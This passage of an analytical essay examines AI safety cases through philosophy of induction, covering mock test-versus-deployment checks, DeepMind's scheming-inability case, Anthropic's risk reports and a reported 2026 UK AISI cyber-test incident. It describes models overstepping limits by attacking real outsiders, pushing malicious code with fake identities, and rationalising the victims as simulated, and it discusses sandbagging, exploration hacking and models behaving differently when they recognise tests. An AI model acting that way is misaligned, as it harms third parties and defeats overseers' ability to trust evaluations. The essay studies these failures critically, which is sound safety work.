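Readers of the argument discussed a way round it. A developer could build two artificial settings, a mock test and a mock deployment, and see whether the model can tell them apart. Written out, the reasoning would be:

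(1) The model cannot tell the mock test from the mock deployment.

(2) The mock pair is at least as easy to tell apart as the real pair.

(3) So the model cannot tell a real test from a real deployment.

Step 1 is already hard to establish. The mock deployment has to be safe, so it is really another test. A capable model might correctly recognise both settings as tests and behave well in both. Its identical behaviour would then be no evidence of whether it could recognise a real deployment.

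Even if the developer could establish step 1, it would still need step 2, which compares the mock pair with the real pair. That comparison requires knowing how hard it is to tell a real test from a real deployment, which is what the exercise was supposed to find out. The developer might have overlooked a difference that makes them easy to tell apart. If so, the mock pair probably lacks that difference, because the same people built both pairs.

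Someone who doubts step 2 can ask for evidence that mock pairs are a good guide to real ones, and the argument then begins to resemble Popper's hierarchy of principles of induction.

| | Popper's hierarchy | The mock-test argument |
|---|---|---|
| What is to be justified | A law of nature, inferred from observations | "The model will behave in deployment as it did in tests" |
| First premise needed | A principle for inferring laws from observations | "The model cannot tell tests from deployment" |
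| Premise needed to support that one | A principle for inferring first-order principles | "The mock pair is at least as easy to tell apart as the real pair" |
| And the next | A principle for inferring second-order principles | "Mock pairs built this way are a reliable guide to real pairs" |

On both sides of the table, anyone who doubts one row has to rely on the next. Popper's principles become more general with each step, so the ornithologists could at least turn to other patterns in zoology and then to the history of other sciences. But every premise in the mock-test argument concerns the same gap between safe settings and dangerous ones. The developer can build a second mock pair to check the first, but the second has to be safe too, so adding levels brings the developer no closer to the dangerous setting it wants to know about.

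The developer has one advantage over someone defending induction, because it has already observed how its older models behave in deployment. It can compare how a released model behaved in tests, in mock deployments and with customers. To apply the results to a new model, it must assume that the new model is no better at recognising real deployments. The figures from Li and colleagues are a reason to doubt this, since the newest model in each company's family was the best at recognising them.

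A developer that states step 2 without arguing for it is openly assuming it. The developer would beg the question if it argued that the mock pair must be a fair substitute because the model behaved equally well in both settings. A model that recognised both settings as tests would also have behaved equally well in both, so only someone who already believed that the mock deployment had fooled the model could accept this as support.

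Another suggestion was to build a series of tests, ranging from obvious to lifelike, and note the point at which the model stops recognising them. This works if the model reports honestly. A model that foresaw the experiment could claim not to recognise the lifelike tests, although that takes more cunning than recognising them. The method is therefore more convincing for weaker models, which developers worry about least.

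### Asking people to tell the difference

As a partial answer, the researchers who described the safe-to-dangerous shift have proposed using people in place of the model. A red team, meaning a group that a company asks to find weaknesses in its systems, would try to work out whether it was in a test or a truly dangerous deployment. The team could use real programming tools, run jobs on the company's computers and explore the internet. If skilled people with help from AI cannot tell the two apart, a model of about the same ability probably can't either.

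This avoids the problem with mock pairs. Every earlier check had to be run in safe settings because nobody trusted the model. A company has other grounds for trusting its own staff, so it can let them work in settings where it would not yet allow the model. A reviewer who suspects the model of behaving well only in tests could accept the red team's findings and still keep her suspicion, so the findings provide independent support by the standard set out earlier.

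The proposal depends on the premise that the red team is at least as good as the model at telling tests from deployment. It divides this task into searching for evidence and interpreting it. According to the proposal, people could compete with an expert-level model at searching. Interpreting is harder, because language models can infer a surprising amount about where a text came from. The red team would therefore train a classifier, based on the model itself, on transcripts of the red team's sessions and the correct answer for each. The classifier could use the model's skill at interpreting text without giving the model any chance to act. The main gap is that a model might also use this skill to decide where to search next, which the red team can't imitate. The proposal acknowledges this gap and has no strong evidence about how much it matters.

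The people's situation also differs from the model's. Some differences, such as people's sense of passing time, help the red team, so they only make the check stricter. One reader raised a more serious objection. A company might use a model a billion times, and the model could wait for the most convincing of those occasions. A red team that examines a few hundred settings learns almost nothing about that occasion.

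The designers claim only a rough limit, for models up to about the level of a human expert, and they expect models far beyond that level to recognise tests. They add that their method would not rule out scheming altogether. It assumes that a model has steady aims and is waiting for an opportunity. If a model is more like an actor who takes on a character in each conversation, a malicious character could first appear in deployment, without the model having recognised anything.

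So the developer no longer needs a further mock pair to justify the last one. The regress stops at an open assumption about the relative skill of people and models. Researchers could at least examine this assumption by giving people and already released models the same transcripts, with known right answers, and seeing who does better. Passing the check would support the assumption for those models, but the developer would have to repeat it as models improved.

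### Arguing that the model cannot deceive

Developers can also set aside the question of what a model would do. If it isn't able to deceive the people who oversee it, then it matters much less whether it is disposed to. Google DeepMind has published a safety case of this kind for scheming, which it defines as knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argue as follows:

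(1) To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human.

(2) This model does not have both.

(3) So this model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were misaligned.

Situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about one's circumstances and use them. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight. "Top human" means better than 95% of people. Step 1 rests mainly on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight, such as code review and security monitoring, has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies. Phuong and colleagues infer that a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

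The evidence for step 2 comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, run on seven models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a typical stealth test, the model has an official job, a secret side task and a monitor to avoid. In one test, an assistant helped people with a hiring decision while secretly steering them to the weaker candidate. People with no assistant, or with an honest one, chose correctly 97% of the time. When the assistant, whether a person or a model, was secretly working against them, they chose wrongly between 35% and 56% of the time. The models were at least as good at misleading them as human researchers were. In the tests of situational awareness, the model could finish a job only by noticing something about its own set-up that nobody had explained.

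No model passed more than two of the five stealth tests or three of the eleven awareness tests. The safety case would fail only for a model that passed at least four stealth tests and at least nine awareness tests. Phuong and colleagues concede that the exact cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but modest changes to them would not have altered the result.

These tests have an advantage over alignment tests because the testers openly tell the model to be stealthy or to break rules, so they do not need to catch it off guard. Recognising the test affects the result only if the model then deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. Phuong and colleagues say that they took no measures against sandbagging.

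### What the outside reviewers found

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues), after each had spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praise DeepMind for making the argument and the tests public, but could not establish whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research. The case also did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "internal deployment" covered a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 staff.

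They use two accidents to argue against step 1. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required exceptional stealth. DeepMind could answer that these were mistakes and that its claim concerns deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur who submitted the same faulty update would have faced the same checks, which failed. CrowdStrike is the better example because the reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, or deaths and injuries, and Knight Capital lost less than half that sum.

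On step 2, the reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They concluded that the stealth tests give moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human stealth *on those tasks*, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. Support for the deployment claims is weaker because the reviewers doubted the generalisation premise, which in this case is that a model that failed in the tests would also fail in deployment.

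An inability case replaces a claim about what the model will choose to do with a claim about what it can do, which was meant to make this premise easier to defend. But the reviewers point out that the tests still observe behaviour, while the claim is about capabilities the model is supposed to lack.

### From "did not" to "cannot"

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. The logic is the same as with Popper's swans. One success shows that a model has an ability, but a model that has failed a thousand times might still succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more effort.

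In Popper's terms, a model's failures on test tasks corroborate the claim that it cannot deceive its overseers only
 if the tests were severe, meaning that the model would probably have passed them had the claim been false. Fifty tries at each task are a severe test if the model is doing its best, but not if it is sandbagging.

The possibility of sandbagging limits how much a reviewer can learn from any number of failures. Suppose she starts with even odds on whether a model is capable of scheming, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a capable one would deliberately fail every test. An incapable model is certain to fail every test, and a capable one has at least a 10% chance of doing so, so the failures raise her odds that the model is incapable to at most 10 to 1. More tests of the same kind cannot raise the odds further, so she would need evidence about sandbagging.

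A developer would beg the question by arguing that a model with such low scores for stealth and awareness is not cunning enough to sandbag. The low scores show a lack of cunning only if the model was trying, which is what the reviewer doubts. Phuong and colleagues do not argue this way. They list the lack of measures against sandbagging among the limitations of their work, so they openly assume that the model was trying.

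The assumption was reasonable for the models they tested, because the transcripts show those models making clumsy mistakes, such as repeating an approach that had already failed. But a model that scores low on these awareness tests may still recognise that it is being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only two of the eleven tests, yet Li and colleagues found that it could distinguish test transcripts from real ones well above chance (AUROC 0.76). The DeepMind tests measure whether a model detects and changes its own set-up, and Barrett and colleagues were right to call them narrow.

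A model can also underperform unintentionally. Phuong and colleagues tried to find good prompts for the Gemini models and reused them for the others, so they are less sure of the results for the others. When they told models about the relevant settings in the awareness tests, success rates rose dramatically. They take this to confirm that the models lacked awareness, and it probably does. But the inability therefore depended on what the models had been told, and in deployment a model's instructions may include a good deal of information about its set-up.

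Training offers a stronger check than prompting. A developer can train a copy of the model on correct solutions to some of the tasks and then test it on others. According to the red-team proposal, an expert-level model is unlikely to be able to resist this training. If the copy still fails, the reviewer has a reason to believe that the model lacks the ability, and this reason doesn't depend on the model's willingness to try. The developer must still assume that the training would have worked on a model with the ability, but it can test this assumption on models it has trained to hide what they can do.

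DeepMind also applies its case to a model's "immediate successors", which requires generalising from one model to the next. Its own results suggest caution, because some scores rose sharply between two models of the same generation. On one stealth test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, scored 65. The best human participants averaged 76. On one awareness test, the success rate rose from 22% to 78%. Deep Think still passed too few tests to invalidate the case.

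### Building the inability in

Feakins and colleagues identify a gap in an earlier inability template. The template rests the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. That argument would have to include the generalisation premise.

Feakins and colleagues propose looking for reasons for safety throughout a system's life. In their worked example, a developer removes information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data before training begins. If the model later fails questions about nerve agents, the reviewer knows of a cause that gives her reason to expect failures on untested questions too. She can check the filtering without relying on the model's answers. The filtering is unlikely to be perfect, since they accept that nobody can remove every relevant text from so large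 a collection.

An inability to deceive is harder to build in, because deception doesn't depend on any particular body of facts. In their worked example, Feakins and colleagues propose addressing deceptive models with better supervision in training, monitoring after release, and evidence that a model was aware of being evaluated in fewer than "X%" of cases. They leave the number for developers to fill in. A developer would have to get it from tests, and would then need reasons to think it meant the same thing outside them.

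Developers also have a commercial reason to remove this kind of inability. They have no reason to want a model that knows about nerve agents, but they do want one that understands its own tools, limits and circumstances, because it is more useful. Barrett and colleagues observe that DeepMind will be working to create many of the abilities that its safety case relies on the model lacking. They recommend that the case state in advance what behaviour would show that it no longer holds.

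## Anthropic's risk reports and the cyber test of July 2026

An argument from inability gets weaker as models improve, so developers also need reasons to think that a capable model will not misuse its abilities. Anthropic has published several long reports that try to give such reasons, based partly on tests and partly on how its earlier models turned out.

### The argument in the reports

In 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The report concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The company found its general reasons for confidence reassuring but not "sufficient on their own", so it also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and saw evidence that the report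 left out. Both agreed with its overall assessment of the risk but had doubts about parts of the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much more elaborate. Its section on misalignment mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and another model, which it calls Model 2. It distinguishes misalignment the company knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain circumstances. The table summarises the main steps and marks where each relies on tests, on earlier models, or on similarity between old and new.

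| Step | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| (1) The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. | Tests |
| (2) Known misalignment will probably do little harm. | Tests and conduct in use |
| (3) Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely, for reasons (a) to (d). | |
| (3a) Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely. | Earlier models' conduct, and similarity to them |
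| (3b) Experience with adversarially designed training makes it somewhat unlikely. | Experiments, and similarity between that training and the normal kind |
| (3c) The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it. | Similarity to training whose results are known |
| (3d) The alignment assessment makes it unlikely. | Tests |
| (4) Severe, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic has missed will probably do little harm. | Tests in varied contexts |
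| (5) Safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and are somewhat likely to prevent one from the pervasive kind. | Tests of the safeguards |
| (6) So the risk of catastrophic harm is low. | Steps 1 to 5 |

Two further claims support the conclusion: that the company has thought of the threats that matter, and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

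Each of the four reasons for step 3 is weaker than step 3 itself. Weak evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but how strong depends on whether the pieces could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model has severe hidden misalignment, and each of the four findings is four times as likely if it has none. If the findings are independent, the odds that it has none rise to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1. If a single blind spot could have produced all four findings, they may be worth little more than one, and the odds may be close to 4 to 1. Reasons (3a) and (3d) probably share blind spots, because much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models comes from similar assessments.

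Anthropic lists several ways the argument could fail. It warns that "capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale", which would break the connection between earlier models and new ones. It also warns that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", which would weaken the tests, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". Anthropic therefore acknowledges the two premises it uses to apply the record to a new model, that the models are similar and that the tests are reliable. But it does not quite treat them as open assumptions, because it concludes that the risk is low without making that conclusion conditional on them.

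The similarity premise matters even more between full reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, keeps the rating of "low" and refers readers to the August report for the reasons. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, described the alignment risk update as "a Delta", meaning a list of changes from the previous assessment. Listing only the changes saves time, but it works only if everything left out has stayed the same.

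Outside review can help, depending on what the reviewers see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they have to rely on the company's account of what it observed.

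### Black's self-supporting arguments

Reason (3a) comes close to saying "this way of assessing models has worked, so it will work on the next one". That resembles the classic rule-circular argument from induction's past success, which the philosopher Max Black defended in the 1950s. His rule was roughly this:

If most As observed in a wide variety of conditions have been B, infer that the next A will probably be B.

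He then applied the rule to its own history:

(1) In most observed uses of this rule, in a wide variety of conditions, true premises have led to a true conclusion.

(2) So the next use of the rule on true premises will probably lead to a true conclusion.

Black called this argument self-supporting and denied that it was viciously circular, since a person can believe the premise without believing the conclusion. The premise could also have been false, if the rule had mostly failed. Black thought the argument could properly strengthen someone's existing confidence in the rule.

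Wesley Salmon replied that bad rules can support themselves just as well. He described a gambler who always expects a change of luck and reasons that if most As have *not* been B, the next A probably will be. This rule has nearly always failed, so by the rule itself it will probably work next time. Salmon also described a crystal gazer who looks into the ball to check whether crystal gazing is reliable, and sees that it is. If the gambler and the crystal gazer can argue as Black does, then Black's argument gives no reason to prefer induction to their methods.

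In 1962 Peter Achinstein argued that Black's argument was circular. Anyone who offers premise 1 as a reason for conclusion 2 assumes that premises of that kind support conclusions of that kind, which is what the argument is meant to show. Black answered that a person can follow a rule without first asserting that it is reliable. Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise supports him, because it shows that requiring every rule to appear as a premise leads to an infinite regress. But Black's answer shows only that the argument is not premise-circular, and it gives someone who is unwilling to follow the rule no reason to do so.

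James Van Cleve offered a different defence of Black's kind of argument in 1984. He was an externalist about justification: he thought a belief can be justified because the method behind it is in fact reliable, even if the believer cannot show that it is. A child who sees a dog in good light knows it is there without having any theory of eyesight. Similarly, if induction is reliable, people who use it on its own track record can come to know that it is reliable. The crystal gazer gains no such knowledge, because crystal gazing doesn't work. Van Cleve's view explains this difference, but neither the person using induction nor the crystal gazer can use it to find out whether their own method is reliable.

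Salmon's objection fits safety cases best, because a safety case has to persuade a reader who is entitled to doubt it. Even if Van Cleve is right that a company with a reliable assessment method knows its model is safe, a regulator would still need to know whether the method is reliable. A company with an unreliable method could have written the same report in good faith.

### When a track record is circular

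As the earlier example of the six models showed, a track record can be independent evidence for a reviewer who trusts induction and doubts only the company's tests. She needs to know how those models behaved without relying on the company's own assessments, for example from complaints, court cases or outside investigations.

The argument does become rule-circular if the company's only evidence that its earlier models behaved well is that its own assessment methods found nothing wrong. It would then be using those methods to show that they are reliable, as the crystal gazer does.

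The evidence about earlier models is mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran using a partner company's exercises. One, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. So when the company cited its experience with earlier models in an April report, it didn't know that this experience included a serious incident. New monitoring software that Anthropic tried on the transcripts would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the software relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A track record compiled with such a monitor would look cleanest for the models most able to explain away what they did.

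The same assessment shows one way to reduce the circularity. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The search found all four of the incidents that the company already knew about, which is evidence of its reliability that doesn't depend on trusting Claude to check itself. But four is a small number, and the search may be worse at finding kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

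The August risk report also contains a section labelled as Claude's review of the risk assessment. Treating Claude's approval as a reason to trust Claude would be rule-circular. A criticism from Claude would not have this problem, because people can check it for themselves.

### What the record suggested before July

In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released. It added that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles, was much more capable than earlier models, and worked with less supervision.

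Tests at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in the same month had mixed results. In some, the model had to decide whether to continue sabotage already under way. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute asked readers to interpret the results cautiously, because models were getting better at recognising tests and its tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

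Anthropic had also seen milder cases of what went wrong later. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. So the record suggested that the models misbehaved occasionally and without much harm.

### The test

In late July 2026 UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well models carry out cyberattacks. It asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a network, and ran the task 122 times in total. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, to see the most the models could do. Both were common practice, but the public doesn't get the models in this form.

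In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

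Some of the tasks were faulty. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), their instructions barred the model from the network it needed for the intended solution. A model may be more likely to break the rules when they leave it no way to finish the task. This is only part of the explanation, because the models behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

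### The replays

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, the incident might show only that the model was confused about where it was. UK AISI investigated and announced the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

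On long tasks, software regularly replaces a model's history with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading phrases, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25.

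The researchers also stopped the model and asked it about the situation. After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. When they let it continue instead, it attacked as often as before. Most of the other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, although for some, the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers reworded the question. A developer that tests a model by asking what it would do therefore also needs the premise that the model acts on its answers, which was false for Mythos 5 on this task.

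When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its answers often contained bad reasons for doubting it. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. About a third of the answers included the argument that a well-designed exercise must have a dependable solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this is circular, because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the intended solution, which would be true only if the maintainer was part of the exercise.

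They call this pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured it, because a model that rationalises its way past an obstacle finishes more tasks. They admit their evidence for this cause is indirect. They also had to rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not show why it acted as it did.

The model in July treated real people as part of a test and behaved badly, rather than recognising a test and behaving well. In the replays, clear evidence that the maintainer was real made so little difference that it is hard to dismiss the behaviour as a misunderstanding. The institute now advises testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. OpenAI has found that models say this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where it was presumably untrue.

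### Which premises failed

The incident refuted the premise that Anthropic's assessment before release would reveal any misalignment this serious. Anthropic conceded that, for the similar incidents it had found itself, its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added one, but it expects that other gaps remain.

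One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that the assessment always works. It does much less damage to the claim that the assessment usually works. The track-record formula gave a developer with six successes out of six a probability of 7/8 for the next model. If the seventh turns out to be a failure, the general form of the formula gives

(6 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 7/9, or about 78%

However, the formula treats all the models as equally relevant. If more capable models are more likely to find harmful ways round an obstacle, the newest model's failure is better evidence about the next one than the older models' successes are.

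UK AISI had made the same kind of inference itself. It had judged that leaving the internet open was an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

On Van Cleve's view, anyone who had trusted these methods for hard cybersecurity tasks would have held an unjustified belief, because the methods were unreliable there. But before July, their position would have seemed to them the same as that of someone with a reliable method.

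Once an incident reveals misbehaviour, that misbehaviour counts as known misalignment, so it falls under step 2 of Anthropic's argument instead of steps 3 and 4. The company can then study it and build safeguards against it. A reviewer should still ask what the discovery implies for steps 3 and 4, because a method that missed one serious problem may have missed others. Anthropic did become less confident overall. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to the recent incidents.

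### What the unusual settings leave standing

Other premises survived because the July test did not examine them. The test provides little evidence about whether Claude would attack anyone during ordinary work, such as helping a customer with a spreadsheet. The institute reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The test did not examine the safeguards either, because the institute had switched off the filters. When Anthropic ran the filters from a released model on the three main incidents in its own September assessment, it found that the filters would have blocked all three.

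This defence is stronger for use by customers than for use by Anthropic's own staff. In the August report, the company considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from internal use. UK AISI drew a similar lesson from the incident, warning about capable agents that exceed their authority in research settings or with privileged access. A test with open internet access, no filters and a long, frustrating task is unlike anything most customers do, but it may be quite similar to some work inside an AI company.

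Another risk is that developers will protect the general premise by adding an exception each time it fails. Popper objected to rescuing a refuted theory with an extra assumption that nobody could test separately. The claim that models misbehave like this only in cybersecurity exercises is at least easy to test. A developer could give models equally hard tasks in accounting or chemistry, with no permitted solution and a tempting forbidden one, and see what they do.

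UK AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This remedy depends much less on predicting the model's behaviour. It still requires confidence in the barriers, but engineers can inspect a network's settings in a way they can't yet inspect a model's intentions.

### Whether newer models are better

The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios resembling the July test and ran eight models through them several times each. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

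| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
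| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged an attack wrong or outside its task, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it didn't think an attack would work. A developer who expected GPT-5.5's more capable successors to score zero too would have been wrong, because more capable models overcome more obstacles. To argue from one model to the next, a developer has to know why the earlier one behaved well and show that the reason still applies.

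The OpenAI results also show that newer models are not always safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its two predecessors. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, but the attacks were still outside its assigned task.

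Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer models suspected a test much more often, both in their reasoning and when questioned.

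Suspicion of an alignment test would have to be almost universal to account for the whole improvement. Suppose that a newer model had the same tendencies as Mythos 5, and so attacked in 60% of the runs it took at face value, but never attacked when it suspected a test. By a rough calculation, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%, and in 99.5% to bring it down to 0.3%. Counting remarks about tests in the model's reasoning can't rule this out, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Training could also be responsible for part of the improvement and suspicion for the rest.

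Anthropic has some independent evidence that training helped. In experiments for its September assessment, it found that adding more alignment exercises to the reinforcement learning stage reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept out of training. The experiments compared models that differed in their training, so the finding doesn't depend on assuming that the newer models are better. But the evaluation was another test, and the extra exercises may also have taught the models what alignment tests look like.

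The size of the improvement depends heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own simulation, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. In the institute's scenarios, those two newer models attempted delivery in 1% of runs or fewer. The two studies counted somewhat different actions, but a difference of thirty times or more suggests that neither rate is a good guide to behaviour in a third situation. Whenever the newer models took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation, they first said that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

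The claim that newer models are safer in use therefore depends on the premise that they would show similar restraint when nothing made them suspect a test. Nobody has established this, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't be confident of it. Anthropic could state the premise as an open assumption, or look for evidence in real work that the models had no reason to think was a test. It would beg the question if it cited the low attack rates as proof that the models had changed, because a model that had only become better at recognising alignment tests would have produced the same rates.

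## A debate-based safety case that keeps training during deployment

The safety cases so far all infer everything the model will do after release from its record before release, in a single step. If the model's later work reveals a fault that the tests missed, these safety cases include no way to deal with it. A company could instead keep checking the model's work after release and retraining it on what the checks find. The model would then have to generalise only from one round of training to the next.

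Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build a safety case on this idea. They call it a sketch because some of its evidence depends on research that nobody has done yet. It concerns an AI agent that is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside the company that built it. Developers send a question to a data centre with no outside connection, and the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours, replacing a week or two of human labour. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results.

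### Debate as a way of training

Training a model with rewards requires someone to judge its answers, and people may judge badly when the model knows more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested having a second, similarly capable model attack the first one's answers. A human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides which model won the debate, and training rewards the winner.

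Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large software change. The second model objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function, and after a few exchanges they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

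A dishonest debater may still win by hiding its error. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that factors exist, but finding them could take impossibly long. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't say which, so it can't show the judge a mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

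Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to remove the reward for the trick. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The prover then earns a reward by identifying a probability that is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give every range a small chance of containing a factor. The prover can't locate the factors either, so it earns almost no reward.

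### The four claims and what they assume

Buhl and colleagues had this protocol in mind. Their argument has four main claims:

(1) Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.

(2) An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.

(3) Continued training keeps its error rate low during deployment.

(4) In this setting, an agent with such a low error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

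By "honest" they mean only that the agent's answers are correct.

Claim 1 depends on exploration. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, so a debater that never tries a winning counterargument will not learn to use it. A model might deliberately avoid some arguments to stop training from changing it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model has not passed up large rewards, but they say they don't know how to get one. One of their suggestions is to use the best of many attempts by a trusted model to estimate how much reward an honest effort should find.

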